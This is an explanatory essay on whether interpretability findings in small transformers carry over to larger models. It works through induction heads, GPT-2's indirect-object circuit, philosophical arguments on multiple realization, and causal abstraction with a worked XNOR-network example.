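# When a mechanism found in a small model counts as present in a larger one

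## What it means to say that two models share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Researchers mostly study small networks, because they take little compute to run, anyone can download them, and they have few enough parts to examine one at a time. The findings matter mainly because they might also hold for the large networks in commercial use, and researchers often write as though they did. Whether they do depends on what counts as the same mechanism being present in both.

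A mechanism consists of parts of a model and the causal interactions through which they together produce a behaviour. The idea comes from philosophers of science, who describe mechanisms in biology and economics as entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). The source model, usually the smaller one, is where researchers found the mechanism, and the target model is where they say it is also present.

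### Transformers, features and circuits

The models in question are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. In between, the model keeps one long vector of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, each layer performs the update

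$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l$$

where $h^l$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f^l$ is what its MLP block adds.

An attention head carries information from one token's residual stream to another's. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token and, separately, what to copy from it. A head "attends" to the tokens it gives a lot of weight. For example, a head working at the end of a sentence can copy a name from the beginning. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time, passing its vector through two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues say they have had much less success understanding them than understanding heads. Heads and MLP blocks are the model's components. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter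 model from 2019 that much of this research relies on, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors that pass through it) that represents some property of the input or of the planned output. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", which may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" for both the direction and the property it represents. Two models can easily represent the same property, such as "pet", along unrelated directions.

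A circuit is a subgraph of a model, made up of components and the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a behaviour on a task. The best-known circuit has only two attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues found it in toy transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. Suppose the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", has occurred once in a text, and "D" has just appeared again. The first head has already recorded in the residual stream at "urs" that the previous token was "D". The second head, at the new "D", uses that information to attend to "urs" and raise its logit. This second head is the induction head, and it carries out the rule [A][B]…[A] → [B] for any tokens A and B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test for induction heads by giving the model a repeated random sequence of tokens, so that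 knowledge of English cannot help. A head passes if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and measuring how the model's performance changes. They may set the part's output to zero or, less disruptively, to its average over many inputs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the outputs of all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

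Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the stored activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" as another name for the technique. In work on causal abstraction, researchers use that name when they test whether a model responds to such swaps as a proposed algorithm would.

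The second running example is a task, indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* because a simple procedure solves it: collect the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They then traced a circuit in GPT-2 small that, on their account, roughly follows this procedure.

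### Why a head's address does not carry over

Suppose a researcher finds two heads that keep track of noun phrases in Pythia-14m, a model with six layers of four heads, and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, uses this imaginary finding to ask what anyone could carry over to a second model. The address certainly cannot carry over. Head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is. The numbers are labels, and the algebra shows why: the output of an attention layer is a sum over its heads,

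$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{head}_i(X),$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) spells this out: permute the heads, moving each one's weight matrices along with it, and the layer computes exactly the same function. With 12 heads there are 479,001,600 orders to choose from in every layer. A second training run from a different random start has no reason to settle on the order of the first, even with the same architecture and the same data.

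A feature's coordinates in the residual stream are as arbitrary as a head's number. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Layer numbers do mean something, since layers run in sequence, but they aren't comparable between models of different depths. The counterpart of layer 4 in a six-layer model could be layer 4 in a 24-layer model, or it could be layer 16, which is also two thirds of the way through. The original finding doesn't determine which.

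Philosophers commonly distinguish a type from its instances. *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the distinction to Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page holds about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the". Peirce called the word a type and its occurrences tokens or instances. "Instance" is the safer term here because "token" already means a piece of text. Two particular heads in one trained copy of Pythia-14m are an instance and exist nowhere else. Saying that a larger model has the same mechanism means that it contains another instance of the same type.

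The difficulty then is describing the type. "Moves information between tokens with attention heads" is too broad because it fits every transformer, while a description that includes the exact weights is too narrow because it fits only one. Useful descriptions lie somewhere between, and measurement alone doesn't settle which one to use. Olsson and colleagues stated their choice explicitly. Analysing the weights of large models with MLP blocks was too complicated, so they defined induction heads by what the heads do on repeated random sequences, and left open whether the heads work internally as they do in the two-layer toy models. Under this definition, a head can count as an induction head without doing the job the type is named for. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found such heads, whose output serves as a pointer to where the repeated name first appeared.

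In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes several axes along which two circuits can correspond, such as their function, their position and when they appear in training. Trott thinks that only function is strictly necessary.

### Five things to specify

Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 small's mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI) is also present in a larger model. Others can check this only once the claimant has specified the behaviour, the range of inputs, the grain (how finely the mechanism is described when comparing the two instances), the mapping allowed between the models, and the error tolerated. Wang and colleagues specify most of these.

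They measured the behaviour as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, however. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores GPT-2 small's completions as right or wrong and reports 79.7% accuracy. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but ranking "Mary" above "John" is also a different behaviour from producing "Mary", and the heads that account for the first need not account for all of the second.

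The inputs came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one 0.7% of the time on these inputs, but 23% of the time when "Mary had a good day" is inserted before John gives anything away, so that both names occur twice. Adding a sentence does not by itself raise the error rate, which is 0.4% when the added sentence repeats John instead. A larger model that handled the altered sentences correctly might still match GPT-2 small on every template. Whether the two share a mechanism would then depend on whether the claim was meant to cover sentences outside the templates.

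Wang and colleagues described their circuit at the level of attention heads, and it has 26 of them. They did not intervene on MLP blocks in their main experiments, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. Heads are a convenient unit but perhaps not a natural one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single heads, like single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct level of description, and would choose the level by what the explanation is for. The choice affects which models count as sharing a mechanism. If the mechanism is "strike out the repeated name", any model that solves the task by that procedure has it, whichever components it uses, but if the mechanism is 26 heads with particular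 connections, perhaps only GPT-2 small has it.

The mapping is the only item that a study of a single model cannot provide. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that a small set of heads also acts directly on the logits there, though not all of these heads attend to the two names. If heads are paired by their direct effect on the output, the larger model has counterparts for the smaller one's heads. If the paired heads must also have the same attention pattern, some of those counterparts no longer qualify. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, faced the same choice of how to match heads when they compared retrained copies of one architecture. They looked for each head's best match in a second copy, first within the same layer and then in any layer. The second search gave slightly higher scores,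 which was to be expected because it had more candidates. A less restricted mapping therefore increases the measured agreement, but some of the increase comes from the wider choice of matches rather than from the models themselves.

The circuit on its own, with all other heads held at average values, falls short of the full model's logit difference by 0.46, or 13%. That may be close enough for an average. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model diverge, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole of the original difference. If the tolerance had to cover those sets too, the circuit would not count as a full account of GPT-2 small itself, let alone of a larger model.

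### Why researchers want the inference

The most obvious reason to ask whether models share mechanisms is the work involved in interpreting each one separately. Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers when GPT-3 already had 96. Rai and colleagues observe that if features and circuits do not recur across models, each new model needs its own interpretation, task by task. Automated tools for finding circuits reduce this work, but Trott argues that people would still need to generalise, because even with a catalogue of circuits for every model, they would need terms to describe how the models resemble one another and how they differ.

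Ablation and patching also require a model's weights, which the developers of many large models do not release. Even developers who release the weights usually do not release retrained copies or checkpoints saved during training. Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share an architecture and a training recipe, is one of the exceptions, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from it.

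The inference from small models to larger ones matters most for safety uses. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms and predicting their behavior in untested situations. These aims concern deployed models rather than small ones such as GPT-2 small. Bali and colleagues call the stability of circuits across retrained copies of a model a prerequisite for overseeing AI systems at scale, and stability across copies is a weaker requirement than stability across model sizes.

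Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones. To extend the claim to large models, they relied partly on continuity. Many of their measurements change smoothly from small models to large, and they suggested that the simplest explanation is that the mechanisms are the same. They acknowledged that confounds could undermine this argument. A single mechanism at every size would produce smooth curves, but so could a gradual shift to other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour as models get larger.

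## Multiple realization: when different structures count as one kind

Since the 1960s, philosophers of mind have argued about whether a human, an octopus and a machine could all be in pain when their insides have little in common. If they could, pain would be a case of multiple realization, in which different underlying structures, called realizers, carry out one kind of process. The realizers in that debate are mostly brains. Similarly, in language models, the process might be ruling out the repeated name in a sentence, and the realizers would be particular sets of heads and weights.

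Some of the philosophers use the corkscrew as a test case. A waiter's corkscrew has a single hinged lever, which the user braces against the rim of the bottle. A double-lever corkscrew has two arms that rise as the screw goes in and lift the cork when the user pushes them down.

### Putnam and Fodor

Hilary Putnam introduced the multiple realization argument in 1967, against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. In the central passage, quoted in Kim (1992), *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, he says that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to name a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam argued that no such state exists. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes, its effects and how it interacts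 with other states. *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (Polger and Shapiro, 2023) explains his comparison with computing through the example of a word processor, which runs on many kinds of hardware, so it would be a mistake to identify it with the electrical events in one machine.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to the sciences other than physics. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law concerns monetary exchanges, and some of those involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would have to be a long list of alternatives. Fodor wrote it roughly as

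$$Sx \leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx$$

where $S$ is a property that the higher-level science studies and each $P_i$ is a physical one. Something is a monetary exchange if and only if it is a $P_1$, or a $P_2$, and so on. Fodor thought the list would be "wildly disjunctive" and that physics would have no laws about it as a whole. Economics can still have laws about monetary exchanges.

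He also expected those laws to have exceptions. Suppose an economic law is that $S_1$ leads to $S_2$. It holds in a given case because the physical realizer of $S_1$ leads, by physical law, to one of the realizers of $S_2$. If some realizer of $S_1$ has no such connection, the economic law fails there, although no physical law is broken. The same could happen with a generalisation about language models. "Models with this circuit complete the sentence correctly" might hold for most ways of building the circuit and fail for one, and the general description would not show which one.

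The two corkscrews are one kind by Fodor's standard. A mechanical description that covered every corkscrew would be a list of different mechanisms, which someone who wants to open a bottle doesn't need.

### Whether evidence carries over from one realizer to another

Kim accepted that mental states have many realizers and asked what follows for evidence. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, but someone then finds from the records that every one was jadeite. "Jade is green" no longer looks well confirmed, because the samples are strong evidence about jadeite but no evidence about nephrite. The generalisation lacks projectibility, the property that each observed instance gives more reason to expect the next one to fit.

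Declaring jadeite-or-nephrite to be a single kind doesn't help. If it did, every F that is G would also help confirm "everything that is F or H is G", for any H at all. That statement implies that every H is G, so observing Fs would confirm claims about Hs that nobody had looked at. Kim considered the objection that any kind can be split in this way, since emeralds are all either African or non-African. He replied that the problem arises only when the realizers are disparate. African and non-African emeralds are, as far as anyone knows, similar in the ways that matter, so evidence from one group does carry over to the other.

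He then applied this to minds. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This law holds because of how human brains work. Martians with different wiring may feel pain too, but the human evidence gives us no reason to expect the law to hold for them.

An inference from a source model to a target model uses samples from small models to support a claim that also covers large ones. Findings about a circuit in GPT-2 small are evidence about its counterpart in a much larger model if the two are like African and non-African emeralds, which are the same mineral. They are no evidence if the two are like jadeite and nephrite, different minerals that are both called jade, even when both models pass the same behavioural test. Studying more small models cannot settle which case holds, just as studying more jadeite could not show whether nephrite is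 the same mineral. Someone has to examine the large model, which the inference was supposed to make unnecessary. Philosophers of science call this difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

In the experiment on synthetic sequences, for example, zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance but not the largest. The heads had passed the same test in all three models, but passing it did not support the same prediction about what would happen without them.

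Kim's objection is limited, however. He granted that pains in different species can share a pattern of causes and effects, since on the functional view that pattern is what makes them pains. Whatever follows from the pattern alone carries over. Any induction head will show prefix matching and copying, because that is the test for being one. Anything that depends on how the head does this, such as which earlier head supplies its information, may not carry over. Likewise, someone who has used only waiter's corkscrews can predict that a double-lever one will get the cork out, but not that the teeth on its arms will wear down.

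The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports a related argument by Colin Klein (2008) that few of the discoveries scientists have made about brittle steel hold for brittle glass. Kim went further and concluded that kinds with disparate realizers are not scientific kinds at all. McClamrock flatly rejects that conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. Their dispute matters less for inferences between models, because evidence about one realizer may not support conclusions about another even if Kim was wrong about what counts as a scientific kind.

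Kim recommended explaining psychology separately for each species, or for each type of physical structure. He conceded that individuals might differ so much that a type would have very few members and might not be worth studying. He thought it fortunate that humans do not differ that much, though he guessed that they are less alike than cars of a single Chevrolet model. For language models, the corresponding types might be model families, sizes within a family or, in the worst case, single training runs.

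### Coarse functions and fine structures

Putnam's argument depends on humans and octopuses sharing a kind of mental state but not a kind of brain state. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspected that philosophers get this result by using different standards for the two comparisons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the charge, philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that loosely similar inputs and outputs are enough to make two states the same, but describe brain states finely, so that small differences are enough to make them different. Bechtel and Mundale held that the mismatch between mental and brain kinds disappears once both are described at the same level of detail.

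Two corkscrews appear to perform one function with very different structures if we describe their function broadly, as removing corks, but their structure in detail, down to every hinge and rivet. If we describe both function and structure broadly, the corkscrews share one function and one structure, since both are screws with levers attached. In a detailed description of both, they have two functions and two structures, because one pulls a cork when the user lifts a single handle and the other when the user presses down two arms.

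People who compare language models can also make the mistake of describing behaviour coarsely and mechanism finely. "Both models do indirect object identification" is about the coarsest description of what they do, while a list of 26 heads is a fairly fine description of how. GPT-2 small makes many more errors when an inserted sentence makes both names appear twice. If a larger model gets those cases right, the two models behave differently at that finer grain, and we should expect their circuits to differ too.

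Bechtel and Mundale supported their case with the practice of neuroscientists, who identify brain areas partly by what the areas do and partly by comparing species. Researchers study vision in macaques to understand it in humans. This has worked well, which we wouldn't expect if every species saw by different means. Sungsu Kim replied, in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, that this is the wrong sort of evidence, because homologous structures, which two species inherited from a common ancestor, are little help in finding out whether a function could have different realizers. Kim argued that useful evidence comes from traits that arose independently.

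The Pythia models share an architecture and a training recipe, so they are in much the same position as the macaque and the human. If they agree, that is a good reason to expect another Pythia model to agree too, but a much weaker reason to expect it of a model that another developer trained on different data.

### Which differences count

Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not count as different realizations of a corkscrew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't either, because the two metals do not differ in the properties that make them suitable for pulling corks. A difference counts only if it affects how the thing performs its function. Shapiro used this to pose a dilemma for believers in multiple realization. If two realizers share most of the properties that matter, they aren't different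 realizers. If they share few, then few laws apply to both, and those that do are "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice.

Polger and Shapiro later turned the idea into a test, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Multiple Realization Book* sets out in full. Two sorts of thing, A and B, are different realizations of one kind if they meet four conditions:

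1. One science or system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second system to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The difference between them is distinct from the variation that occurs within the shared kind anyway.

Waiter's and double-lever corkscrews are different realizations of one kind because they differ in the levers that enable them to pull a cork. A difference in metal alone, such as steel versus aluminium, doesn't count, since both designs come in both metals.

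Some differences between language models also clearly don't count as multiple realization, such as the order of a layer's heads or the rotation of the residual stream. The two procedures by which small networks learn to do clock arithmetic, known as the clock and the pizza, look more like multiple realization. Most cases will be harder to judge, because applying the fourth condition requires knowing how much variation is ordinary. Retrained copies of a model could provide a baseline. If two sizes of Pythia differ no more than two training runs at the same size do, there is little reason to say that the larger model has a new realization.

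Polger and Shapiro used their test to argue that multiple realization is rarer than philosophers assume. One apparent example comes from an experiment in which neuroscientists redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. But the rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones on tests of visual discrimination, and the closer their vision came to normal, the more the cells in their auditory cortex had rearranged to resemble visual cortex. The difference in structure came with a difference in function, as Bechtel and Mundale would have predicted.

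The reviewer worries that the test makes sameness too easy to find. Polger and Shapiro say nobody should simply assume that a machine with a humanlike mind would have processing units relevantly different from a brain's. But if silicon circuits can be relevantly similar to neurons, it is hard to see what would count as relevantly different.

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, gave a general reason to expect many realizers. Natural selection favours variants for their effects, so when two structures have the same effects, it does not favour one over the other. Given enough time, several such structures will therefore evolve. Training resembles selection in that its loss depends on the model's outputs, so two sets of weights that always produce the same outputs score equally well. But training runs with the same architecture, data and optimiser have far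 more in common than two evolving lineages, which may lead most of them to the same solution. Rosenberg's argument is a good reason to look for differences between models, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Twenty million simulated circuits

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which different neurons fire in turn and drive muscles of the stomach. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of the synapses between them. They then compared the resulting rhythms with recordings from lobsters. About 2% of the versions, some 450,000, produced a realistic rhythm. Among these, the strengths of individual synapses and membrane currents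 varied widely.

Because the parameters came from a systematic search, the study shows what such a circuit could be like rather than how much real lobsters differ. Whether it shows multiple realization depends on how finely the circuits are described. All 450,000 have the same mechanism if it is described coarsely as three connected cells that take turns firing. They differ on a finer description, where a weak current in one place may work only because something elsewhere makes up for it. Ken Aizawa calls these compensatory differences and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts them as a genuine form of multiple realization.

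For Kim's question about evidence, how two circuits respond to a disturbance matters more than whether they share a label. Suppose an experimenter blocks a current that one circuit depends on heavily and another hardly uses. The first may lose its rhythm while the second continues, and measuring the undisturbed rhythm more precisely would not have predicted this. Similarly, two language models with the same accuracy on a task could perform differently when someone ablates a head or gives them an unusual prompt.

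### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Kim, Bechtel and Mundale all write as though examining structures properly would reveal which are of the same kind. Craver (2009) was less sure. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* discusses the view that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. If that were right, scientists could hope to settle disputes about kinds by finding the mechanisms. Craver argued that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where a particular mechanism stops. If he is right, finding the mechanisms can't settle those disputes neutrally.

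Where a mechanism's boundary lies can depend on why someone is describing it. The lever of a waiter's corkscrew works only by pushing against the rim of the bottle. An engineer studying the forces would include the rim in the mechanism, but a shopkeeper taking stock of corkscrews would not. Wang and colleagues faced the same choice when they drew the boundary of their circuit around attention heads and left out the MLP blocks, although the task also depends on them.

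The classification is only partly a matter of convention, though. People can choose whether to predict the effect of removing a particular head or only the model's answers on ordinary sentences, but once they have chosen, whether two models agree is not up to them.

### Neural networks as realizers

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) consider whether neural networks might realize human mental abilities. Much of their argument also applies to the question of whether two networks share a mechanism. They separate two claims that philosophers often conflate: that kinds of mental state are not identical to kinds of brain state, and that psychologists can therefore ignore the brain. They accept that multiple realization supports the first claim but deny that it supports the second.

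Their example is chess, which people can play on a board, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. No physical property makes something a pawn. Yet an observer who didn't know the rules could learn a good deal from the physical details of an ordinary set. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a clue that they move the same way. A set of coconuts might offer no such clue.

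A small model can be worth studying even if a larger one does the same task with differently arranged parts, because the small model's parts may be easier to tell apart. But what researchers learn from it applies to the larger model only if both models carry out the same procedure. The small model supplies a hypothesis that researchers still have to test on the larger one.

McGrath and Russin also object to how Bechtel and Mundale match brain states across species. If "brain area" must also cover parts of an artificial network, it can be defined only by function, not by anatomy. A brain area then has many realizers too, so the original problem recurs one level down. The behavioural definition of induction heads in Olsson and colleagues raises the same problem, because it fits heads in models of every size, and those heads may still differ in how they work.

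Polger and Shapiro argue that we can't infer that neural networks allow multiple realization just because they compute and a computation can run on anything. They say this inference confuses two meanings of "abstract". A Turing machine with infinite memory is abstract because it is a mathematical object, and no physical thing is identical to it. A description of a physical system is abstract only because it leaves out some details. Physicists describe balls rolling down a slope in this way, and nobody infers that rolling has many realizers. "Strike out the repeated name" is an abstract description of GPT-2 small in this second sense. It leaves out the heads, but that is no evidence that other models fit the description, or that those that do use different means.

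### The dilemma of grain

Anyone who claims that two models share a mechanism has to choose how finely to describe it. A more detailed description predicts more but seldom fits a second model. Shapiro found the laws about mousetraps dull because a description coarse enough to fit many kinds of mousetrap predicts little about any of them. Fodor pointed out the opposite problem. If economists recognised as many kinds of monetary system as there are physical realizations of money, their laws would have no exceptions, but only because there would be no generalisations left to state.

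For indirect object identification, the description "the model outputs the name that occurs only once" is true of nearly any competent model, because it means only that the model can do the task. The description "some heads detect the repeated name, and later heads use that information to avoid copying it" could more easily be false, because it predicts that ablating the detecting heads will make a model worse at choosing between the names. A complete list of the 26 heads and their connections predicts the effect of ablating any one of them, but perhaps only in GPT-2 small.

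According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober held that science aims at both depth and breadth and that no objective rule determines which is better. A particular use narrows the choice. Someone who wants to edit a mechanism in a large model needs a description detailed enough to predict what the edit will do. If the description that the two models share is coarser than that, the small model is not much help.

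There may well be descriptions in between that several models share and that still predict the results of interventions. Whether there are depends on how much the models differ. Kim similarly said that a general human psychology is possible only because humans happen not to differ too much in the physical respects that matter to it. Whether models of different sizes are similar enough in the respects that matter is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one mechanism to another.

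## Causal abstraction: a formal test for running the same algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description is true of a complicated system. It compares the description and the system by intervening on both. For example, a description might say that some heads detect the repeated name, and later heads use that information to avoid copying it. This is a claim about causes, so if it is true of a model, changing the information that the early heads pass on should change the model's answer in a predictable way. Since a description need not mention heads or layers, the same one can be tested on models of different sizes.

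*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to run an algorithm. Early answers, including one of Putnam's from 1967, required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states that preserved their order. Critics argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. David Chalmers later added that the system must have separate parts, with causal relations that mirror those between the algorithm's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep that requirement and try to define "mirror" exactly.

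### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations and whose functions come from the weights. A computer program can also be written as a causal model. If a model $\mathcal{M}$ has no loops, we can run it by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward. $\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{M})$ is the resulting list of values, one for every variable in $\mathcal{M}$.

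An intervention changes some of the functions. A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, so that the variable keeps one value whatever its parents do. Giving a model an input is a hard intervention on its input variables. An interchange intervention fixes an internal variable at the value it takes on a different input, which for a neural network is the same thing as activation patching. The input on which the model is running is the base, and the input that supplies the value is the donor. (Papers usually call the donor the "source", which has nothing to do with a source model.)

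Other interventions replace a function with a new function instead of a constant, for example by turning one logic gate into another. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow these if they combine as hard interventions do. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two target the same variable, the later one must override the earlier.

### The condition for a match

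Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a low-level model, such as a network, and $\mathcal{H}$ a high-level one, such as an algorithm. Comparing them takes two maps. The map $\tau$ translates the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

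$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first, carries it out on the algorithm and runs that. Both routes have to end with the same values. The condition comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which used it to decide when two causal models are consistent descriptions of one system at different levels of detail.

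The maps may leave some of the network's settings and interventions untranslated, but every setting and intervention of the algorithm must correspond to at least one in the network. If $\omega$ covered only changes to the input, the condition would only require the network and the algorithm to give the same answers. It becomes a claim about mechanism when $\omega$ also covers changes to intermediate steps.

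Constructive abstraction is a special case in which the maps have a simple form. Each variable $X$ of the algorithm gets its own group of the network's variables, $\Pi_X$, and a function $\pi_X$ that turns the group's values into a value of $X$. The groups don't overlap, and network variables outside them are ignored. Together, the functions $\pi_X$ form the alignment map. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the $\tau$ and $\omega$ built from these functions satisfy the equation above.

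### A circuit and a network that match

In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. Psychologists use it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write it as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ:

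$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

They also build a small network by hand, with four inputs $\mathbf{x}$, two hidden layers $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of four units each, and one output $y$. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Three weight matrices connect the layers. The first makes each unit of $\mathbf{u}$ a difference between two inputs:

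$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad u_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The second combines those differences, and the third produces the output:

$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - u_3 - u_4), \quad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_3 + u_4 - u_1 - u_2)$$

$$v_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2), \quad v_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_3 + u_4)$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 + v_2 - 0.99v_3 - 0.99v_4)$$

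The paper omits the minus signs from the two weights of 0.99 in the third matrix. Without them, the network would give the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes the signs in its formula for a larger version of the network.

The alignment map pairs each $A_i$ with $x_i$. It pairs $B_1$ with the units $u_1$ and $u_2$, and $B_1$ is 1 if they are equal. It pairs $B_2$ with $u_3$ and $u_4$ in the same way. It pairs $C$ with $y$, and $C$ is 1 if $y$ is zero or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

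Take the input (1, 1, 0, 1), in which the first pair match and the second differ. The network computes

$$\mathbf{u} = (0, 0, 0, 1), \quad \mathbf{v} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 1), \quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.99) = 0.01$$

Since $y$ is above zero, it translates to $C = 0$. The circuit has $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so it also gives $C = 0$.

For an interchange intervention, keep that input as the base and use (1, 0, 0, 0) as the donor. On the donor the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying only $u_1$ and $u_2$ into the base run gives

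$$\mathbf{u} = (1, 0, 0, 1), \quad \mathbf{v} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 1, 1), \quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.99 - 0.99) = 0$$

which translates to $C = 1$. In the circuit, the donor has $B_1 = 0$. Fixing $B_1$ at 0 while $B_2$ stays at 0 gives $C = 1$, so the two agree again. This is the wrong answer for the base input, and the algorithm correctly predicted that the intervention would cause it. A network that solved the task without using $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have gone on giving the right answer.

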